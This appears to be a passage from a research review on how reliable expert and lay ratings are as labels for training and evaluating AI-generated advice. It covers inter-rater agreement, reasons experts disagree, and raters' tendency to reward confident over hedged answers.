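In *BizSage* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five raters with doctoral-level training in economics or business scored 100 literature surveys, research ideas and research plans from seven AI systems. The ICC was above 0.70 on every scale. If that is the ICC for the five raters' average score, a value of 0.70 would mean only about 0.32 for a single rater.

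Both studies used material that varied in quality, which makes a high ICC easier to reach. Wu and colleagues sampled outputs "to cover the full quality range". The EnterpriseBench transcripts came from five ways of running a model. In the main experiments, the automated judge's average scores for the best and worst of these differed by more than one point out of ten.

The ICC depends on how much the memos vary in quality, even when a consultant's accuracy stays the same. If a consultant's scores typically miss a memo's true score by one point, the error variance is 1. When the memos range from hopeless to excellent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. When they are all fairly good, with a standard deviation of half a point, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

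In EnterpriseBench, the automated judge's overall scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.89 with the human averages but a rank correlation of 0.74. A minority of very weak transcripts could produce this difference, because everyone scores them low even when raters disagree about the order of the rest.

The raters in BizSage also had a description of what each score meant. For example, a 5 for grounding required every citation to be real, correctly attributed and appropriately used. Agreement was strongest on grounding, where a rater can look up the citations, and on relevance to the question. This is weak evidence of how closely experts would agree on whether a premium line will pay for itself.

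A different calculation makes these ICCs easier to compare with the 71% figures. If scores follow a bell curve and raters are equally strict, two raters who compare two randomly chosen items will pick the same winner with this probability:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ICC of one rater) / π

With an ICC of 0.20, two raters would pick the same winner only 56% of the time. With EnterpriseBench's single-rater ICCs of 0.54 to 0.73, they would do so 68% to 76% of the time. So although EnterpriseBench reports ICCs of up to 0.89, its raters would agree on a winner about as often as the experts who compared research reports. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because a strict rater lowers the ICC without necessarily changing which item wins.

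That calculation assumes pairs drawn at random from the whole range. Developers who collect preference labels usually compare answers to the same request from one model or a few similar ones, and these answers tend to be closer in quality. As answers improve and become more alike, experts may agree less often even though their judgment has not worsened.

### Can a model do better than the experts agree?

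Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their model, which writes scoring criteria for each request, picked the experts' preferred report in 65.7% of the test pairs. They conclude that it closed most of the gap to the upper bound and that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

However, the 71.4% figure measures how often one expert agrees with another, and either can be wrong. The model was tested against the majority vote of at least three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's choice.

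Suppose that one report in every pair really is better and that each expert picks it with the same probability, p. If their errors are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

The solution is p = 0.83. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time. For a majority of three to be right, either all three experts or exactly two of them must be right:

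p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

A perfect model would therefore match 92% of the majority labels, and a model at 65.7% could still improve a great deal. By the same reasoning, GDPval's automated grader could in principle agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with one another.

But some pairs are surely harder than others. At the opposite extreme, the experts might all see the same winner in 43% of the pairs and choose at random in the other 57% because they find the reports equally good. Two experts would again agree 71.4% of the time (43% plus half of 57%). No model can predict random choices, so 71.4% would be the best possible score, even when measured against the majority's choice, and Lv and colleagues would be right about the ceiling.

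Three votes per pair cannot distinguish these possibilities, since all three experts would agree on about 57% of the pairs in either case. Ten votes per pair could distinguish them. If all pairs were equally hard, most would split about eight to two. If the experts were certain about some pairs and indifferent about others, many votes would be unanimous and many would be close to five against five. The variation between topics suggests that the truth is somewhere between these two cases, which puts the ceiling between 71% and 92%. What a developer should do with a split vote also depends on whether it reflects a slip or a real difference of opinion.

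All of this depends on experts not making the same mistakes. Under the guidelines for the research reports, experts were to count "hedging without substance" against a report. The advice is sensible, but experts who also applied it to honest statements of uncertainty would tend to choose the wrong report in the same pairs.

Suppose this happens in a fifth of the pairs, so that each expert picks the worse report 83% of the time in those pairs and the better one 83% of the time in the rest. The experts still agree 71.4% of the time, because agreement does not depend on which report they favour. The table shows how often a perfect judge of quality would match their labels in each of the three situations.

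| Why experts disagree | Agreement between two experts | Perfect judge matches one expert | Perfect judge matches majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| Clear winner in 43% of pairs, coin tosses in the rest | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Independent errors, plus a shared mistake in a fifth of pairs | 71% | 70% | 75% |

If the experts share a dislike of stated uncertainty that usually leads them to favour the wrong report in a fifth of the pairs, a model that has learned the same dislike could match 92% of the majority labels, while a perfect judge would match only 75%. Adding more experts would widen this gap, because the majority would then favour the wrong report in that fifth of the pairs almost every time. The perfect judge's score would approach 80%, and the model's would approach 100%.

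### How reliability limits validity

Inconsistent ratings cannot follow decision quality closely, because part of each score is noise. The limit is a square root:

highest possible correlation with decision quality = √reliability

A rater's scores can correlate with quality no more closely than they correlate with their own stable part, the average that many similar raters would give. When the ICC is 0.20, that correlation is √0.20, or 0.45, for a single rater. A single expert's scores therefore could not correlate with decision quality above 0.45, even if similar experts were right on average. Averaging the scores of 16 such experts raises the limit to √0.80, or 0.89.

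Comparing ratings with outcomes lowers the limit further, because outcomes depend partly on luck. If decision quality explained only half of the variation in firms' results, the scores of one expert with an ICC of 0.20 could correlate with those results at no more than √(0.20 × 0.50), or 0.32. A weak correlation between an expert's scores and later profits may therefore come from noise in both rather than poor judgment.

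High agreement among raters does not guarantee that their scores are valid. Raters who score advice by its word count will agree perfectly, but their scores may have no relation to whether a firm should follow the advice.

Kiuchi and colleagues found a less extreme case when they had four language models score the same counselling conversations three times each. For overall quality, the ICC between a model's repeated scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, well above the ICC for a single human expert. Yet three of the four models, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked two groups of conversations in the opposite order from the counsellors, though Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.06 points.

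In one group of conversations, the AI counsellor was told only to be supportive and encouraging. In the other, the same model followed a script that made it reflect the client's words back before asking each question. The human experts gave the scripted conversations an average of 3.22 and the unscripted ones 2.39, while GPT-5.5 gave the scripted ones 4.14 and the unscripted ones 4.61. The experts criticised premature advice and shallow responses to emotion, whereas the models often gave higher scores for a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan. More human experts or more runs of GPT-5.5 would make each average more stable but would not settle which group of conversations was better.

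## Is disagreement among experts error or information?

Averaging the scores of 16 consultants gives a steadier figure than asking one, but whether it is a better figure depends on why they disagreed. If one misread the accounts and another was in a hurry, averaging cancels much of the error. But experienced consultants can also hold different, defensible theories of how a small firm succeeds, and averaging their scores can then produce a view that none of them holds.

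Suppose three consultants agree that a furniture maker should relaunch as a premium brand only if customers will pay more and the firm has enough cash to last the year.

| Consultant | Will customers pay more? | Is there enough cash? | Relaunch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each consultant follows the rule, but the panel's majority answers break it. The panel votes two to one that customers will pay, that the cash is sufficient and that the firm should not relaunch. A developer who used the majority label for each question would train a model on these contradictory answers.

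Two checks help distinguish a mistake from a considered view. A consultant with a settled standard should give the same plan roughly the same score months later, and the consultant's past scores should help predict the next one. A consultant who passes both checks may still be applying a poor standard.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that expert disagreement reflects considered views. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as correctness, empathy and the severity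 of potential harm.

For a single psychiatrist, the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.09 on boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.30 on active listening. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. Their ratings differed more on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than on replies about ADHD (0.46 points).

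In interviews afterwards, the three raters each described a different approach. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Rater B cared about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances and, because a model cannot see these, wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Jafari and colleagues consider all three approaches legitimate and conclude that averaging across the raters produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment.

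The disagreement is clearest in the scores for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, but the rubric reserved a 4 for replies that clearly stated the model's role, so A may have interpreted that requirement loosely. Separate questions about whether a reply disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it needed to would have shown how much of the disagreement was about values.

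Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of -0.20 for boundaries. Alpha resembles kappa but works for any number of raters and for graded scores. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also lower alpha, as it lowers kappa. For example, if one of two raters gave every reply a 4 and the other gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about -1.

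Preference labels would remove that difference, but they would also remove C's objection. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, so two replies chosen at random would both have a 2 from C about 85% of the time. C would then have no preference between them on boundaries, and the other two psychiatrists would decide the label. Even three psychiatrists who all agreed with C could not express the objection by choosing between two replies that both lacked a disclaimer.

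The harm scores fit the interviews less well. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw more harm. But a 5 on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so if C followed it, C saw the least harm of the three raters. B, not the safety-minded A, gave the lowest scores. With only three raters, it is easy to find an outlook for each that seems to explain their averages. No rater scored the same reply twice, so the study cannot show how stable those outlooks were.

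### When raters have to guess the facts

Rater B also mentioned a simpler reason for disagreement. Raters had to imagine the person receiving each reply, and two raters who imagined different people could disagree even if neither made a mistake and both had the same philosophy.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined how often physicians disagreed when rating replies in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing language models. A total of 186 physicians, usually two per case, judged whether a model's reply met a particular criterion in 29,511 cases. Physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time.

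In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer, but in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Physicians who all recognise that a medical question is open may well agree on whether a reply handles it properly.

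The type of uncertainty still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how lenient the physicians were overall explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. The physicians could still hold rival philosophies, because a philosophy would make a physician stricter about some things and more relaxed about others, which an overall average can hide. Most of the variation, 82%, was specific to particular cases. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate lasting differences of view from passing ones.

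Requests for strategic advice often leave out needed information too. If nobody tells the consultants how much cash the furniture maker has, one may assume six months' worth and favour the relaunch, while two assume six weeks' worth and oppose it. The majority label records the more common guess but omits that the answer depends on the bank balance, so training on it doesn't teach a model to ask the owner.

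### Predicting one expert at a time

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested whether experts' past scores predict their later ones. Experts with at least five years in language technology, computer science or materials chemistry gave 3,109 scores, across six dimensions, to 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. Technical experts judged matters such as feasibility, while business experts judged whether customers needed the product and how large its market was. Consultants also consider these questions, although the study did not involve advice to a particular firm.

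Agreement varied widely by dimension. For ideas in language technology, alpha was 0.48 on market size and 0.33 on innovativeness, but -0.08 on competitive advantage and -0.23 on customer need. In materials chemistry, it was 0.46 on innovativeness and below 0.10 on every other dimension.

Hirota and colleagues found figures higher than alpha when they asked only whether experts put the same ideas in their top half, and they concluded that the disagreement had structure. Their measure divides the number of ideas both experts put in the top half by the number at least one of them put there. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and some of the reported values were no higher. Alpha is 0 at chance, so the higher figures alone do not show that experts agreed more about the top half.

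Their experiment with automated judges is better evidence. A language model predicted one expert's score for an idea after seeing other ideas and their scores. The personalised judge saw that expert's own scores, while the aggregate judge saw only other experts' scores. The table shows how well each judge did, using alphas for GPT-5 mini and matches for the Qwen3 models in the main experiments. Guessing would give matches of about 50%.

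| Dimension | Alpha with the expert: aggregate, personalised | Expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half: aggregate, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | -0.08, 0.08 | 59%, 64% |
| Technical validity | -0.04, -0.01 | 46%, 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24, 0.23 | 68%, 56% |
| Competitive advantage | -0.03, -0.12 | 66%, 64% |
| Customer need | 0.19, 0.40 | 61%, 62% |
| Market size | 0.05, 0.26 | 49%, 67% |

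The personalised judge did better partly because it could learn how strict the expert was. For example, one idea applied a patented method of customising software to electronic medical records. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. Both judges described the idea in similar terms, but the personalised judge gave it a 2 and the aggregate judge gave it a 4.

On market size, the personalised judge was also much better at picking out the expert's favourites, which differences in strictness can't explain. The experts apparently had their own consistent ideas of which markets were large, and a majority label would discard the minority's. On customer need, the personalised judge matched the expert's scores better but was hardly any better at finding the expert's top half. Much of the disagreement there may have been about strictness, which preference labels remove anyway. On competitive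 advantage, the expert's own past scores did not help the judge, so there is no evidence here of a personal standard that a majority label would lose.

The aggregate judge had no access to the target expert's scores, so it was at a disadvantage if experts differed consistently in any way, and the experiment shows that some did. But a personalised judge copies an expert's errors along with their insights, and Hirota and colleagues had no sales or profit data to show which expert was right. A pooled score can be better at predicting which products would sell, even if it predicts each expert's scores less accurately.

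### Do experts agree with themselves?

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of business proposals and asked experts to rescore some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, if experts often change their own scores by a point on scales with only four or five levels, a one-point gap between two experts is weak evidence that they hold different theories.

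Lin and colleagues also had nine experts write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, score as each expert did. They used model editing, which changes a few of the model's internal values. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and more accurate for only one.

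Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that the criteria, written after the original scoring, may be rationalisations. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews. But the small model may also just be bad at applying written criteria. It matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time, whereas picking one of the five scores at random would have matched 20%. This suggests it was using the wrong part of the scale. Innovativeness was also one of the dimensions on which Hirota and colleagues' experts agreed most, so a model's failure to imitate experts doesn't show that the question is subjective.

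### Startups that divide the judges

None of these studies could compare disagreement with later outcomes. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2025) does, using data from 67 venture competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. The judges were mostly entrepreneurs, investors and industry experts, and those assessing the same startup were given the same application. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.13. Gius measured disagreement about each startup as the standard deviation of its judges' scores, then looked up how the startup was doing in 2023.

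In the working paper from August 2024, 20% more disagreement than usual (about 0.2 points) was associated with a third more funding among startups with the same average score. The chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue was also about 2.5 percentage points higher, and the chance of a successful exit (a sale of the company or a stock market listing) was about 2 percentage points higher. The chance of an exit is mostly a forecast by the data company PitchBook. Revenue figures were available for only 586 startups and funding figures for 672.

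The average score still predicted outcomes better than disagreement did. In the paper's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 4-point higher chance of exit, compared with 14 points for the same increase in the average score. For revenue, the figures were about 5 and 9 points. The average score's advantage may be partly self-fulfilling, because high scores bring prizes and attention.

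Gius explains the result with a theory from strategy research. If everyone can see that an idea is good, competitors will copy it and the advantage will disappear, so a lasting advantage requires an idea that some informed people believe in and others reject. Gius's example is Airbnb. The investor Fred Wilson turned it down because he could not see air mattresses on living room floors replacing hotel rooms, while Paul Graham, who founded the startup programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic.

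A famous success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but the theory also predicts that disagreement is a good sign only for unusual ideas, because disagreement about familiar ones is mostly noise. Gius measured how unusual a startup was by comparing its description with the most similar one in the sample. Disagreement predicted revenue, exits and the startup's ranking in the business database Crunchbase only in the more distinctive half of the sample. It predicted funding in both halves, which Gius thinks may be because many investors back any startup that one partner loves. Judges disagreed only slightly more about distinctive startups than about others. One standard deviation more distinctiveness went with 4% to 7% of a standard deviation more disagreement.

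A rival explanation is that judges disagree more about risky ventures, some of which do very well. If so, startups that divided the judges should also have failed more often. Gius found no sign of this, and the estimate is precise enough that 20% more disagreement is unlikely to go with a rise of more than about one percentage point in the closure rate. This is evidence against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a risky startup can also disappoint by staying open for years and earning very little.

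Some of the disagreement came from confusion. Disagreement fell by about 20% in later rounds, after startups had clarified their applications, and it fell just as much when all the judges were new. Judges disagreed most about the business model and least about the team. Former founders were most likely to differ from the rest of the panel.

### When is a split vote worth following?

Suppose five judges score two startups. The first gets a 4 from every judge. The second gets 7, 6, 3, 2 and 2, which also averages 4. Three of the five judges prefer the first, so it gets the majority label. If the second startup is also unusual, Gius's results suggest that it is the better prospect. But the label leaves out the two high scores, and a model trained on it learns to prefer the first startup.

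Enthusiasm can also come from bias. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied more than 7,000 applicants to an American accelerator, a programme that invests in new companies and trains their founders. Judges who read applications alone gave scores 8% to 11% higher when they shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling. These scores were worse at predicting how the startup would do. The difference disappeared when judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring.

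Fitzgerald and Ray also found that choosing startups by their average final-interview score led to fewer failures than choosing them by their single highest score. Choosing by the highest score seemed better at finding the few startups that became extremely valuable, though each rule picked only about 50 or 60 startups that the other did not. This fits the model in *Catching outliers* (2024), in which one enthusiastic partner should be enough for an investment when a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. Otherwise, the investors should require more agreement.

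An investor can back thirty startups that divide the experts, lose money on most and profit from one. The furniture maker has only one workshop, and its best realistic result is probably a few good years, so two consultants who foresee bankruptcy matter more than one who is excited. Some disagreements also have nothing to do with originality. If consultants disagree about how many extra sales a 10% price cut requires, at least one has made a mistake.

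Gius's argument about copying does apply to the choice between competing on price and moving upmarket. Consultants might all want the furniture maker to move upmarket, but its rivals can get the same advice if language models recommend differentiation to almost any company, as Romasanta and colleagues found.

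## Do raters reward confident and fluent advice, and do experts resist it?

The answer that tells the furniture maker to relaunch as a premium brand sounds more confident than the hedged answer, which gives it an advantage before anyone checks the figures. Confidence often helps human advisers too. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was overconfident, and the other was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

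Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. But stating a higher probability doesn't make a call more correct. Suppose two advisers both expect the same ten stocks to rise, one giving each stock a 70% chance and the other 95%. If seven rise, both advisers were right about seven stocks. A common score for the probabilities themselves is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the result, with a rise counting as 1 and a fall as 0. Lower scores are better.

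calibrated adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.21

overconfident adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.27

The overconfident adviser is the worse forecaster, but nobody can calculate this without knowing how the stocks did.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how an adviser's confidence and past accuracy affect credibility. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and whose first five estimates were either all right or all wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these estimates. Confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but advisers who were confident and wrong got low credibility ratings.

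In the second study, participants either could not find out how accurate an adviser had been or had to pay to find out. Confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate, and participants were less interested in buying an adviser's record if the adviser sounded confident. People who rate strategic advice are usually in the same position as these participants, because they rate it before the firm acts and seldom hear what happened.

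Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is reasonable in some settings. Gruning and Krueger contrast environments where confident predictions tend to be accurate with "wicked" ones, where feedback is noisy, late or hard to obtain and confidence does not indicate accuracy. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but a consultant who advises small manufacturers on relaunches may see only a few results in a career, all partly due to luck.

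### Sounding unsure and giving the odds

Raters might prefer a confident answer to a hedged one because they dislike uncertainty or because they dislike advisers who don't seem to know. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested these explanations separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

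In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

There were exceptions. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, an account of the 2018 research, notes that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than ones close to 50%. This fits Price and Stone's results, in which both advisers gave probabilities and the students preferred the more extreme ones. People seem to accept stated probabilities but prefer ones far from 50%.

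The hedged answer gives the premium line a 55% chance, which is close to the number raters would like least, even if nobody could make a better estimate. Raters might prefer the same answer if it instead gave a 90% chance that the firm would survive a trial of one premium piece. Both figures could be well calibrated, but the owner could use only the first to judge how good a bet the new line is.

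Raters also differ from one another. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also appear more expert when their confidence varies between predictions, even if it is lower on average, but someone who rates a single answer cannot see that variation. Wording matters too. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports that people believe the impersonal statement more than the first-person one.

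### An early test with language models

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an influential early experiment on assertiveness in model answers. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of online workers then rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity.

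Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Good answers may also sound more assured, so these correlations don't show that tone raised the ratings. The error counts are more informative. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, and the table compares their results with the crowd's. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
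|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. The crowd reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative answers and at more than half their rate in cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd reported.

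The workers could have done better, since they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers.

An overall impression can also affect ratings of particular qualities. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers a model wrote for a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though an irrelevant answer can be true.

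The only experts in this study were the researchers, who put the word "experts" in quotation marks. Their percentages correspond to errors in about 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so the difference in true error rates could be due to chance. The instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. The cautious instruction was to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Such answers resemble the "not sure" advice that people disliked in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. Their low ratings are weak evidence of how raters would treat an answer that gives a 55% chance and shows its arithmetic.

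### Changing only the words

More recent experiments have kept the content fixed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers a picture and a short description of some behaviour, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. In most cases the researchers had planted a flaw in the reasoning, either a skipped step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They varied only the expressions of certainty. The confident version used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt", and the hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps". Moral questions resemble strategic ones in that a rater can't look up the right answer.

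Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These rates seem to include explanations without a planted flaw, because all three are below the average for flawed explanations, which was about 58%. Some of the difference may therefore come from false alarms, since hedging might make readers suspicious of sound reasoning as well as bad reasoning.

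Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for confident ones. A large effect was unlikely, however. Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who caught it, so if confident wording makes an additional 10% of readers miss an error, average trust should rise by only about 0.11 points. The observed difference of 0.14 is close to that, although the study was too small to distinguish it from zero. Confident wording may affect ratings mainly by hiding flaws rather than by pleasing readers.

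Readers had the most trouble noticing missing steps. They reported an error in 39% of the explanations that left something out, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made the most difference for omissions, and that omissions were also the most common flaw in explanations that models produced without tampering. The advice to relaunch has this flaw if it doesn't mention how much cash the furniture maker would need.

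Hedges can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's moves in a puzzle. When the researchers hedged only the wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the right moves hardly changed. In another condition, the system hedged whenever its own calculations suggested it was uncertain, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on right moves. Acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance.

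People apparently took hedging as a sign that an answer might be wrong, which is sensible if hedged answers usually are. But a model giving strategic advice may hedge because the future is uncertain, even when its recommendation is the best one available. A rater who marks down all hedged advice would then penalise the model for stating that uncertainty accurately.

Replacing human raters with automated graders may not remove the preference for confident answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored pairs of job interview answers with similar content, and each model scored the hedged versions lower, by an average of between 0.41 and 1.30 points. In one pair, the hedged answer said that Big-O notation is used to analyse "mainly" the worst case of an algorithm, and the confident answer omitted "mainly". The hedged answer is more accurate because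 the notation can also describe average cases.

Models also tend to hedge less than people do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than language models when both tried to influence people taking a quiz. If raters miss more errors in confident answers, training on their labels could make models hedge even less.

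### Financial advice in three styles

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tests whether raters prefer a chatbot's writing style to a human professional's. In the study, 285 American adults judged advice on financial decisions such as paying off credit card debt or selling a large holding in one stock. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote a neutral, impersonal answer to each of eight problems. The researchers then wrote two more versions of each answer by hand, one in the measured tone of a certified financial planner who explains principles and trade-offs, and one in the chatty tone of an online forum. All three versions had the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation.

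Participants ranked the three versions side by side for one problem. Of these participants, 47.4% ranked the expert style first, 29.1% the forum style and 23.5% the AI style. Among those who saw no labels, 47.8% ranked the expert style first and 20.7% the AI style, so labels had little to do with the preference for the expert style.

Another paper by the same researchers, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), reports participants' ratings of single answers, apparently from the same experiment. Participants rated the expert style higher than the AI style on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and rated the two about equally on how well the advice acknowledged risks.

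These results suggest that lay people don't always prefer an AI's style or the boldest answer. The winning style had a measured tone and discussed trade-offs, and about half of the participants said that acknowledging risks and uncertainties had influenced their ranking. But all three versions made the same recommendation for the same reasons, so participants were mostly choosing between styles of presentation. They also thought that the expert-style adviser knew more. A language model can easily learn to write like a financial planner, which might raise its ratings without improving its recommendations.

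Kapadia and colleagues cannot say which feature of the expert style people liked, because voice, structure and framing all changed together. Readability was probably part of the appeal, since the AI style scored worst on it. But participants found the forum style at least as readable as the expert style and still trusted it less. The AI style came from a prompt asking for a neutral assistant, so another chatbot, or the same one with a warmer prompt, might have done better. In the study by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, advice professionals judged replies to Reddit posts and preferred the models' replies to the human ones.

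What people hear about a model before using it can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. A web page first introduced the model, sometimes under the name of a stronger or weaker one. People led to expect a stronger model began with a higher opinion of it, and the gap narrowed but did not close after they used the model. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description.

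Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted changes in people's opinions. On two measures, the standardised coefficients were 0.47 and 0.50 for whether the model had met expectations, and -0.01 and 0.11 for the quality of the work, neither of the latter distinguishable from zero. The comparison somewhat favours expectations, because people reported both their opinions and whether the model had met their expectations, so someone in a good mood would score high on both, whereas GPT-5 graded the work. The tasks were also creative, and raters who compare unlabelled answers do not see a sales pitch. But a user who rates advice in an ordinary chat knows which model wrote it and has probably heard how good it is supposed to be.

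### Can experts see through a polished answer?

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an MIT Media Lab study published in *NEJM AI*, 300 non-experts read medical answers from either doctors on an online health platform or a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell whether a doctor or the model had written an answer. Participants rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice, some of it potentially harmful, as a doctor's advice.

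Lay ratings reflected accuracy somewhat, since the model's lead over the doctors disappeared when its answers were inaccurate. But the ratings would have given a patient no reason to prefer a doctor's answer to an inaccurate one from the model.

The experts who rated answers showed bias too. Like the non-experts, they found the model's answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors'. They also rated the model's answers significantly higher when they did not know the source, so they were not judging the text alone. They may have liked the model's thorough style, or knowing that an AI had written an answer may have made them too harsh. They may also have been right that many of the model's answers were better.

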